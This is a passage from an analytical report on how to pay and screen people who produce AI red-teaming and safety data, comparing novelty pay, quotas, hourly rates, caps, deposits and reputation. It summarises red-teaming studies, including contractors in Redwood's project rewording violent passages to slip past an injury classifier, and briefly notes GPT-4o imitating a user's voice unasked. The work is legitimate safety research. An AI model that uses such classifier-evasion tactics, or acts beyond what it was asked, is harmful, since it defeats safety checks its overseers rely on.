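Multiplying novelty by harm offers some protection, because a completely harmless reply earns nothing. But in the first experiment, a faintly rude reply with a harassment score of 0.1 and a novelty score of 0.9 would earn as much as a vicious one with a harassment score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1. A buyer who doesn't want faintly rude replies could pay only for those above a minimum harm level, such as 0.5.

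Walter recommends setting such a minimum before offering any reward for novelty. This is sensible, but nobody in the experiments worked under that rule, because the researchers excluded the weak replies afterwards. Contributors who can't reach the minimum might give up or start guessing. The minimum also wouldn't stop anyone from switching to goalkeeper insults, which can be just as harassing.

### Originality in writing

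Novelty pay has worked better in tasks where nearly every submission is valid. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera. They gave a random half of each group an AI assistant. They also randomly offered each person either a bonus for originality, which at most the top quarter of entries could earn, or a bonus for good technique, which anyone could earn.

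Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus made sales pitches more varied on six of seven measures of meaning and style. Stories were also more varied on most measures, but this could have been due to chance. Among people without the assistant, the bonus had little effect on stories and mixed effects on pitches. Originality came with slightly lower technical quality.

People trying for the originality bonus kept using the assistant but copied less from it. In the typical sales pitch, about 67 per cent of three-word phrases came from the AI, compared with 87 per cent when the bonus was for technique. The AI-assisted texts were still more alike than texts people wrote alone.

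Originality pay may have done more good here because an unusual sales pitch is still a sales pitch, while an unusual attack on a chatbot often fails. But the bonuses also differed in other ways. People competing for originality read that thousands of people were taking part, while the others imagined an assignment for a writing class. The scarcity of the prize may also have mattered. In *The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on getting ideas from employees, dividing the same prize money into more prizes brought in more ideas from each person, but the ideas were less novel.

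### Assigned topics

People can learn from a novelty score that an item resembles an earlier one, but not where to look next. An organiser can avoid this problem by assigning topics. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to the STAR-1 dataset, describes a method for doing so. At Google DeepMind, 225 people used it in January 2024 to produce 8,360 conversations with a company model.

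Software generated instructions for each conversation, choosing at random which rule the red-teamer should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. Red-teamers picked the specific topic themselves. They earned at least a local living wage for their time, so rushing or reusing a conversation that had worked would not have earned them more.

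The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the combinations of race and gender, as the team intended. Non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men were the exceptions, because the team couldn't recruit enough of them. Random assignment also let the team compare combinations, and the model was more prone to stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than you would expect from its separate results for race and gender.

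To compare topics, the team took up to 4,000 conversations from each of several collections and grouped them by similarity into 20 clusters. Two of the collections, Anthropic's from 2022 and one from a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, came from people who were given much freer instructions. The formula for the effective number of contributors can also be applied to clusters, and it would give 20 for a collection spread evenly over all of them.

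| Collection | Instructions | Share in the three largest clusters | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open-ended | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | Open-ended | 43% | 10.3 |
| STAR | Assigned | 56% | 7.4 |

By this measure, STAR had slightly narrower coverage than the others. Its largest clusters were gender and race bias, racism, and medical topics, as the instructions specified. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than structured ones, and that STAR gives the organiser more control over which areas people explore. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. They acknowledge that they compared existing datasets rather than running a controlled experiment, and the collections differed in their models, participants and pay.

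Red-teamers who keep to assigned topics won't find kinds of failure that the organiser left out. The team also included real conversations in which a model had behaved undesirably. Almost half of these, but only about 1 per cent of the STAR conversations, fell into three clusters: advice and recommendations, images and software, and cases where the model couldn't respond. Red-teamers wouldn't have found these failures by following their instructions more carefully. Some of the gap, though, arose because they couldn't upload documents, as ordinary users sometimes can, and many of the failures may have been merely annoying.

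It is also unclear how narrow an assignment should be. In simulated attacks by Feffer and colleagues, instructions that named either a broad type of harm, such as physical harm, or one specific harm succeeded more often than instructions that named a subtype, the level in between. The attackers were language models, and the researchers measured success rather than variety, so a buyer would want to test several levels of detail with people. Experts may need more freedom. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts could treat assigned topics as a starting point.

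### Quotas for each kind of failure

A buyer can set quotas without telling any individual what to write. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety test for which MLCommons, an industry consortium, hired suppliers to write new prompts. The test has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with exactly 1,000 per hazard category, so the suppliers couldn't fill it with whichever hazard was easiest to write about.

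The buyer whose 1,000 red-team prompts covered only three of the twenty kinds of harm on its list could cover all twenty by setting a quota of fifty prompts for each. But contributors could fill each quota with fifty versions of one story. The buyer would then have twenty distinct prompts, fewer than the fifty or so it got without quotas.

A quota also needs a suitable price. If every item earns the same, contributors will fill the easy quotas first and leave the hard ones, much as most of the ten searchers in the earlier example went after the easier of two failures. The buyer then has to raise the price for the hard kinds or accept weaker items, which fill the quota without providing real coverage.

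Choosing categories has a similar weakness to choosing topics. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that one practitioner fixed 22 categories before starting, while another collected conversations first and then grouped them into six types. Grouping afterwards can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had listed, but it comes too late to guide the collectors. A buyer could first collect a small open-ended batch, group it, and use the groups to set quotas for the main collection.

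### Falling prices

The novelty bonus in the two experiments was a form of falling price, since each discovery reduced the bonus that could be paid for the next similar one. A simpler version would group similar accepted items and pay less for each new item in a group.

The contributor in the earlier example could earn four times as much an hour from variations on the locksmith story as from fresh prompts, when both paid $1.50 per accepted item. Cutting the price of variations to a quarter would make the hourly pay equal, and any larger cut would make fresh prompts pay more.

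A gentler scheme might halve the price for each successive repeat accepted, to 75 cents, then 37.5 cents, and so on. The contributor would then earn the most by getting one repeat of each new story accepted before starting the next. That averages about eight minutes and twenty seconds per story and earns $16.20 an hour. The buyer would receive about seven new prompts and seven repeats an hour, instead of 36 repeats and almost nothing new.

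Paying less for repeats reduces duplication only if the buyer can recognise a family of similar stories, and the buyer must also decide whose repeats count. If the price falls only when the same person repeats a story, two friends can take turns to avoid the cut. If it falls when anyone repeats a story, someone who thinks of the same one independently earns less through no fault of their own. People who join late will also earn less for the same work than those who started early, because the price of many obvious families will already have fallen.

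The buyer may want to pay less each time the same weakness is found again, because the hundredth discovery is worth very little. But contributors who can't predict what an hour of honest work will earn may ask for a higher base payment. The buyer could publish the current price for each family of weaknesses before contributors start, which would also show them which families still pay well.

### Caps on each contributor

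Limiting how many items each person can sell is easier than paying for novelty or coverage, because the buyer only has to count items. In Anthropic's 2022 collection, where a few people made most of the attacks, a cap of 100 per person would have raised the effective number of contributors from about 70 to about 220. It would also have cut the collection from about 39,000 attacks to about 12,300, unless Anthropic had recruited more people.

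The most prolific contributors may also be the best. In the novelty experiments, Walter found that the half of participants with the larger bonuses produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harm. This is partly automatic, because the bonuses depended on harm. Still, a buyer who capped everyone equally could replace skilled people with people who rarely find anything.

Capping payments for each idea, rather than for each person, would let a prolific contributor keep earning as long as they kept finding something new. Gray Swan's organisers set a similar limit when they kept at most five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model, but they applied it after the contest, so it didn't affect what people earned. A cap on each person is also hard to enforce, since someone who reaches it can open a second account.

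### Exact copies and repeated ideas

Falling prices and caps on each idea both require deciding when two items are the same. Exact matches are easy to detect and hard to dispute, but changing a comma was enough to avoid one in the 2026 prompt-injection competition.

Some buyers have tried to force more variety by banning words. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) describes a project in which crowdworkers wrote sentences over several rounds. In each round after the first, the researchers banned another five to seven words for each type of sentence, choosing words that revealed the type. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which people had to reword sentences. Banning words typical of earlier answers made the results more varied and improved the models trained on them.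 So did showing people the most unusual earlier answers as starting points.

Those studies were meant to collect many ways of saying the same thing, so new wording was the goal. In red-team prompts, new wording may only disguise a repeated idea, as when a writer who can't use the word "locksmith" writes about a man who mends doors instead.

Jo and Raghavan found a similar gap between wording and content. The first AI drafts of the short stories shared a lot of wording, and many began with some version of "I woke up in". After people edited them, the AI-assisted stories were about as varied in wording as those by people working alone, but they were still more alike on most measures of meaning and style. A check for shared phrases alone would have missed that similarity.

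A semantic check compares meanings, so it should catch the man who mends doors. It needs a cut-off, and any cut-off will produce mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly rejects a fifth of the fresh prompts that would otherwise have passed. In the piece-rate example, an hour of fresh writing would then earn $10.80 instead of $13.50, and the buyer's checks would have to reject 88 per cent of variations, rather than 85, to remove the advantage of writing them. The check can also make the opposite mistake and count the politician and the goalkeeper as two discoveries.

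The most direct way to test whether two prompts exploit the same weakness is to train the model on the first and see whether the second still works. The twenty-round experiment on adversarial sentences did something similar by retraining the model after every round. Retraining costs far more than comparing texts, so it makes sense for batches rather than single items.

### A disputed rejection

A rule against repetition can also hurt people who didn't know they were breaking it. *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024), a report by the business magazine Inc., describes Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia. Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was offering up to $700 for each dataset of questions about a small business with concrete answers, such as sales totals. Remotasks paid for these datasets by the item, though they weren't safety data.

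Alderson submitted five datasets, and the company accepted three and paid her $2,100. In January 2024, she spent a weekend producing 37 more. In April, she learned by email that all 37 had failed because she had repeated certain questions in separate submissions. She says a Remotasks manager had told her this was allowed, and she believes the company owes her $25,000.

Scale AI told the magazine that reviews had taken longer because the project attracted more interest than expected, and that it had paid for all eligible datasets in full. Several contributors disputed its account. A former manager said one person had been responsible for answering contributors' questions about thousands of datasets.

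The company may have had good reason to want 37 datasets with different questions, and it had reason to worry about poor submissions in general. According to Futurism, internal documents that Inc. obtained show that contributors to another Scale AI programme submitted large amounts of gibberish and AI-generated text, and often got paid for it. But nothing in the report suggests that Alderson was trying to cheat. After selling three datasets, she made more as fast as she could, as a piece rate encourages people to do.

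Alderson learned of the problem about three months after finishing the work. The software in the novelty experiments compared each reply with all the earlier ones during the conversation, so a much quicker warning is technically possible. If Remotasks had flagged the repeated questions in the first of the 37 datasets, she could have changed the other 36 or stopped.

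## When is it better not to pay per item?

If Remotasks had paid Alderson by the hour, she would have earned something for the weekend she spent on the 37 rejected datasets and had less reason to hurry. The company would have borne the cost of the repeated questions instead. Whether a buyer should accept that risk depends on how much hourly pay improves the work and how much the work costs to check.

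### The cost of a useful item

In an invented example, a buyer counts an item as useful only if it is valid and distinct. Paying $2 per item brings in 1,000 items, most of them false or repetitive. Paying by the hour brings in only 300 items, at an average of $8 each, but most of them are useful.

| | Piece rate | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Items submitted | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total pay | $2,000 | $2,400 |
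| Useful items | 240 | 192 |
| Cost per useful item, with review at $3 an item | $20.80 | $17.20 |
| Cost per useful item, with review at $0.50 an item | $10.40 | $13.30 |

If *w* is the pay per item, *r* is the cost of reviewing it and *u* is the share of items that are useful, each useful item costs

(*w* + *r*)/*u*

The buyer reviews about four items for every useful one under the piece rate, compared with about one and a half under hourly pay, so hourly pay becomes cheaper once review costs more than $1.60 an item. If an expert paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each item, review costs $10 an item, and a useful item costs $50 under the piece rate and $28 under hourly pay.

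These figures hold only if the reviewer catches every bad item. If the reviewer missed one in ten, 76 bad items would get into the piece-rate dataset and make up 24 per cent of it, while 11 would get into the hourly dataset and make up about 5 per cent.

With review at $3, hourly pay becomes the more expensive scheme if people slow down so much that the same $2,400 buys fewer than about 232 items. With review at 50 cents, hourly pay is cheaper again if the review is an automatic check that contributors learn to game, and the useful share under the piece rate falls below about 19 per cent.

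### What hourly pay changes

Hourly pay removes the incentive to submit near-duplicates, such as a fortieth story about a locksmith, but it also removes the incentive to work quickly. In the Chinese factory experiment, hourly workers produced more after the researchers offered them a bonus for output, but they also made more defects.

Paying a vendor by the hour may not remove the incentive to rush, because the vendor's workers may still have to meet a quota. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that vendors may run their workforces like call centres, with productivity quotas to keep prices competitive.

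Hourly pay also covers failed attempts. In January 2026, Claru, a data vendor, advertised part-time red-teaming work paid by the hour and asked people to log every test, because unsuccessful attempts are useful evidence. Under a bounty, contributors have no reason to record them. A buyer using bounties would have to pay separately for failed attempts to train on them as well as on successes, or to learn which attacks a model resists.

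Paying for time can also protect workers' welfare, which was Anthropic's aim in paying its reviewers this way. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem for red-teamers, because they have to play malicious people and read what the model writes back.

### Redwood's search for rare failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hired contractors to look for rare failures in a classifier. The classifier was meant to stop a story-writing model from adding a sentence in which anyone gets hurt. The contractors had to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5 per cent.

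Redwood recruited labellers through Upwork, the data vendor Surge AI and a Facebook post. It gave them a ten-item test with known answers and audited their work. More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied 95 per cent of the labels.

The contractors saw the classifier's score as they wrote. Redwood later gave them violent passages to rewrite, along with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The table shows the average time to find one failure.

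| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the contractors' finds | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on them | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Contractors also said the task was much more frustrating without the tool. A buyer who pays by the hour benefits directly from the time the tool saves. If the buyer paid a fixed price per find, the contractors would keep that benefit until the buyer cut the price.

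Redwood estimated that a failure contractors found in 13 minutes cost about $8, while finding one by labelling random samples would cost about $10,000. The two methods find different failures, because the contractors could write sentences that the story model would hardly ever produce. But the cost gap is large enough that some kind of directed search is clearly worth paying for.

It is unclear how the contractors were paid. Ziegler and colleagues give no hourly wage, because a third party handled the labelling. A blog post about the project, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, mentions a bounty for finds, but the paper does not confirm this. Surge AI says it prices large projects by the task and suggests that customers who set their own rates pay 30 to 40 cents a minute. The project is therefore weak evidence for or against any way of paying.

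Much depends on the instructions contractors are given. Most of the contractors' finds were borderline, such as a remark implying that somebody had cut a throat the day before. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to get the classifier to accept a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

For its injury classifier project, Redwood told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline examples. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, doesn't blame them for this. He thinks Redwood should have rewarded them for severe failures instead.

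Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the contractors also relied on a handful of similar strategies and probably didn't explore the full range of possible attacks. In one strategy that Surge AI describes, contractors wrote that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then that it hadn't happened. Redwood retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Ziegler suggests retraining after each of many small batches, much like the twenty-round experiment on adversarial sentences. This would help under any pay scheme.

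Working through a vendor also led to a miscommunication that removed the "Unsure" option from the final tests. Reviewers had to classify each doubtful passage as injurious or not, and many borderline passages counted as failures.

### Experts on contract and on staff

Surge AI found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience did best on Redwood's task. Selecting such people is expensive. If interviewing and testing an applicant costs $60 and one in four passes, the buyer spends $240 to find each hire. That adds $8 to each item's cost if the person produces 30 items and then leaves, but only 40 cents if they stay long enough to produce 600.

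OpenAI chooses outside red-teamers based on what it wants to learn, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. For GPT-4, it prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. Red-teamers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, while those testing a known risk may get specific topics and a set reporting format.

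One of these exercises showed that GPT-4o, a model that could speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A buyer paying for items in a fixed list of categories could easily have missed this.

OpenAI doesn't rely on its experts to write large numbers of prompts. For DALL-E 3, it used their prompts as starting points and had GPT-4 write more of the same kind for automatic tests.

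Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this approach takes a lot of time and money and that smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. They call for fair compensation and mental health support but don't say what OpenAI pays. Early access to a model is also valuable to experts with their own research or businesses, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives them an unfair advantage.

Developers also find specialists through intermediaries. In *AI Security Specialist Remote $111/hr*, the recruitment company Mercor advertises hourly contract work testing AI models. Applicants upload a résumé, and an AI interviews them. Mercor welcomes people who can use skills from psychology, acting or writing to probe a model in unusual ways.

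Staff have less reason than outsiders to pad their output, and the buyer can see how they work. But people in the same office tend to miss the same problems. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that employees who red-team may have little training in languages, law, history or ethics, and that their employers' incentives don't reward such knowledge.

Staff can also check what outsiders send in. OpenAI's job advertisement *red team specialist cyber* describes a role testing AI agents, with part of the time spent on Safety Bug Bounty reports that need security expertise. An open bounty brings in varied reports, and the staff who review them have no stake in accepting them, but each review takes time from their own testing.

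### Screening and how people evade it

Vendors say software can do much of the checking. In *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), Scale AI describes AI agents that check each item against the project's rules and pass difficult cases to human experts. Other programs look for redundancy across the dataset, estimate whether a chatbot wrote an answer, and flag unusual behaviour by contributors. The company says the AI labs it works with accept 97 per cent of its data on the first pass.

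This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no error rates for the checks. A high acceptance rate could mean that the data is good or that customers don't look closely. Researchers on Prolific, for example, approved nearly every submission that ChatGPT had helped to write.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions for people who review contractors' work for OpenAI. Reviewers must not use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead. Contractors told Cox that warning signs include repetitive wording and very fast work.

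Reviewers must also not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. But this leaves an honest contractor with no way to answer a mistaken accusation.

Some people do bad work for reasons unrelated to pay. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the models. Hourly pay would not change this, although golden questions might catch it.

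Screening also fails if the person who passes it isn't the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contributors. Outlier's pay rates vary by country, so people in poorer countries can earn more through an account registered in a richer one. Sellers advertise such accounts on Facebook, and some account owners hire others to do the work and split the pay with them.

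The reporters posed as a man with a Spanish phone number and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A member with a Kenyan number started opening an Outlier account in the man's name, using a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed.

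They also tried to buy an account for $70. The seller asked for another $30, then another $50, and never handed it over. When they advertised for someone to work on an account for 40 per cent of its earnings, six people in Kenya talked to them. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests its checks detect some of the trade. People selling such services may exaggerate, so the investigation shows that the market exists but not how large it is.

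Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that all contributors must pass identity checks before they start and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Stricter checks also have drawbacks. The privacy group noyb alleges that Outlier's tracking and biometric checks break European data protection law, according to an AI-written summary published by Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*.

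A buyer who wants Spanish people's views on which answers are offensive would get someone else's views from a traded account, even though the person using it may be good at the job. A team with 40 accounts could also collect payments for agreement by submitting the same answer from several of them.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

A contributor who expects more work has something to lose by cheating. Suppose cheating would bring in an extra $100 this week, with a 5 per cent chance that the buyer notices and ends the contract. Cheating pays unless losing the contract would cost the contributor more than $2,000. If the work pays $10 an hour more than their next-best option for 20 hours a week, they would lose $200 for each week of missed work, and $2,000 over ten weeks. Someone who expects the project to end next week has only $200 to lose.

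Projects can end with little notice. The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former content marketer called Katya who joined a Mercor project. She had an interview with an AI, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. The project paused two days after she began, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. When Mercor offered her another project, she was so afraid of losing it that she worked until she had to sleep, and tired people make mistakes even when they aren't paid by the item.

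Traded accounts weaken this incentive further. The seller demanded a total of $150 from the reporters for an account. If a banned contributor could buy another at that price, a 5 per cent chance of a ban would cost them only $7.50 on average. The true price may be higher, since that seller delivered nothing.

Reputation can also make people too cautious. A red-teamer who needs a high approval rating may avoid strange attacks that a reviewer might reject, even though those attacks are the most likely to be new.

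### Deposits, entry fees and unpaid reports

Instead of relying on future work, a buyer could ask for a deposit with each submission and return it only if the item passes. If *B* is the bounty and *f* is the chance that a false item passes, guessing loses money on average when the deposit is more than

*fB*/(1 − *f*)

With a $100 bounty and a 5 per cent chance that a guess passes, a deposit of $5.30 makes guessing lose money on average, however quickly AI can produce guesses. If the buyer wrongly rejects one real find in ten, an honest contributor loses an average of 53 cents in deposits per submission. But if contributors learn to write false items that pass 30 per cent of the time, the deposit has to be about $43, which many honest people would be unwilling to risk.

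Deposits also give the buyer a reason to reject good items and keep the money. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove that temptation. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of deposits for safety data, so the case for them is based on arithmetic.

A single entry fee is a worse deterrent, because every guess after the first is free. In the same example, someone using AI to make one guess a minute would recover a $100 fee in 20 minutes, while the honest searcher, who earns $18 an hour, would need more than five hours. A fee does make a second account more expensive, but it also keeps out people who aren't sure they will find anything, including some who would have.

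Asking for reports without paying removes the profit from guessing. But it doesn't guarantee a manageable workload, as the curl project found after it ended its rewards. Volunteers may also be unwilling to spend fifty hours looking for one failure.

Unpaid contributions can be useful for coverage. Ordinary users run into failures that red-teamers with assigned topics don't look for, and may report them out of annoyance. People will also attack a model for fun. Ziegler and colleagues thank Kelsey Piper for organising a party to collect more examples for Redwood's classifier.

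### Comparing the designs

In the table, E marks a result from an experiment, sometimes on work unrelated to AI safety. T marks a prediction from theory or arithmetic, and P marks something seen in practice without a controlled comparison.

| Design | Low effort | Duplication | False items | Poor coverage | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Fewer mistakes but slower work (E) | No reward for repeats (T) | No reward for guessing (T) | Buyer can assign neglected topics (P) | Fewer items to check (T) |
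| Long-term contributors | Helps if they expect more work (T) | People may reuse their favourite tactics (P) | Helps if they expect more work (T) | Narrow if a few people do most of the work (P) | Falls once the buyer knows whom to trust (T) |
| Staff experts | Easier to supervise (T) | Colleagues may think alike (T) | Can check outsiders' reports (P) | Limited by their training (P) | Takes time from their own testing (T) |
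| Staged qualification | Selects more careful people (E) | Little effect (T) | Keeps out some guessers (T) | May exclude people with unusual views (T) | Adds the cost of testing applicants (T) |
| Reputation | Helps unless accounts are easy to replace (T) | Helps only if reviewers reject repeats (T) | Helps unless accounts are easy to replace (T) | May discourage unusual attempts (T) | Adds identity checks, which people try to evade (P) |
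| Deposit per item | Discourages careless submissions (T) | Helps only if the check rejects repeats (T) | Makes guessing unprofitable (T) | Deters people with little money (T) | Fewer false items to check (T) |
| Entry fee | Can reduce total effort (T) | Little effect (T) | Little effect after the first guess (T) | Loses some entrants (T) | Somewhat fewer entrants to check (T) |
| Unpaid reporting | Little reason for a long search (T) | People using the same tools send duplicates (P) | No profit from guessing (T) | Can reveal failures in ordinary use (T) | Can still overwhelm reviewers (P) |
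| Bonus for golden questions | Helps if trying harder improves the work (E) | Little effect (T) | Catches some careless judgments (E) | Little effect (T) | Buyer must write and replace questions (T) |
| Novelty pay | More weak attacks (E) | Little change in replies (E) | Can reward harmless oddities (T) | Little sign of new methods (E) | Needs a reliable test of similarity (T) |
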